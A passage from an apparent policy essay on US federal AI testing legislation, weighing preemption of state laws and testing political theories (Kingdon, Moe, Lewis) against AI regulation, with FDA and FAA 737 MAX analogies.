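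A weak federal law is usually worth passing if it leaves state laws alone, but often isn't if it preempts them. Suppose state laws are already worth 3 points a year and the weak federal law would override them. Waiting is then worth at least 30 points over the ten years, and a strong law in year five would add another 35, so a chance of about 29% is enough to justify waiting (10 ÷ 35). The points are invented, but they show why so many safety advocates supported federal rules in general but opposed the June draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years.

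This calculation assumes that a weak law does some good, but a mistaken law could do harm. For example, a government certificate could reassure people about a model that nobody had tested properly, or a required check before release could lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal research. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting the powers least likely to become outdated in the statute, such as access to models, the preservation of logs and emergency orders. They can leave thresholds and test methods to a regulator who can tighten or loosen them.

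American drug law offers some support to each side. The hurried 1938 act gave the FDA practice at judging safety, which Congress built on in 1962. But the act's automatic approvals stayed in place for those 24 years.

### Where the theories fail

Kingdon's account is easier to apply after an event than before it. Afterwards, almost any law looks like three streams meeting, and Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether researchers can define the streams precisely enough to test them. They cite a count of 311 studies that applied the idea between 2000 and 2014, few of which stay close to Kingdon's concepts. In December 2026, one could use the theory to explain why Congress hadn't acted in September, but not to tell whether the window was still open.

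It also seems less suited to Britain, where one party can dominate Parliament, as Cairney and Zahariadis note. British ministers rejected compulsory testing largely because they feared that foreign companies would withhold their models, which has little to do with a shortage of votes or proposals. Downs's theory about bored voters and Moe's about nervous election winners explain little about China's filing system, which became stricter without a new law or widespread public alarm.

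Moe expects regulated companies to oppose the regulator, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all proposed federal testing in 2026. This only partly contradicts the theory, because companies can support a regulator while asking for procedures that would slow it down.

The US testing centre is harder for Lewis and Moe to explain. It had no statute, fixed term or independent income, only its agreements with developers, yet it outlasted its executive order. Patashnik's emphasis on who benefits explains this better. Lewis's measure doesn't count a new name as a termination, so by that measure the centre survived, even though it lost the lead role in reviewing new models and its public safety reports ended. The measure can also overstate what is lost when an agency closes, because the government usually gives the work to another agency. Testing could therefore continue even if the centre closed.

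Aviation shows that a testing regime can last even when its checks weaken. During the years when the FAA didn't know about the simulator result for the 737 MAX, it kept its legal powers and airlines still needed its certificates. The regime had almost every feature that makes one last. Someone outside both Boeing and the FAA would have had to repeat some of the simulator tests to discover that the checks had weakened.
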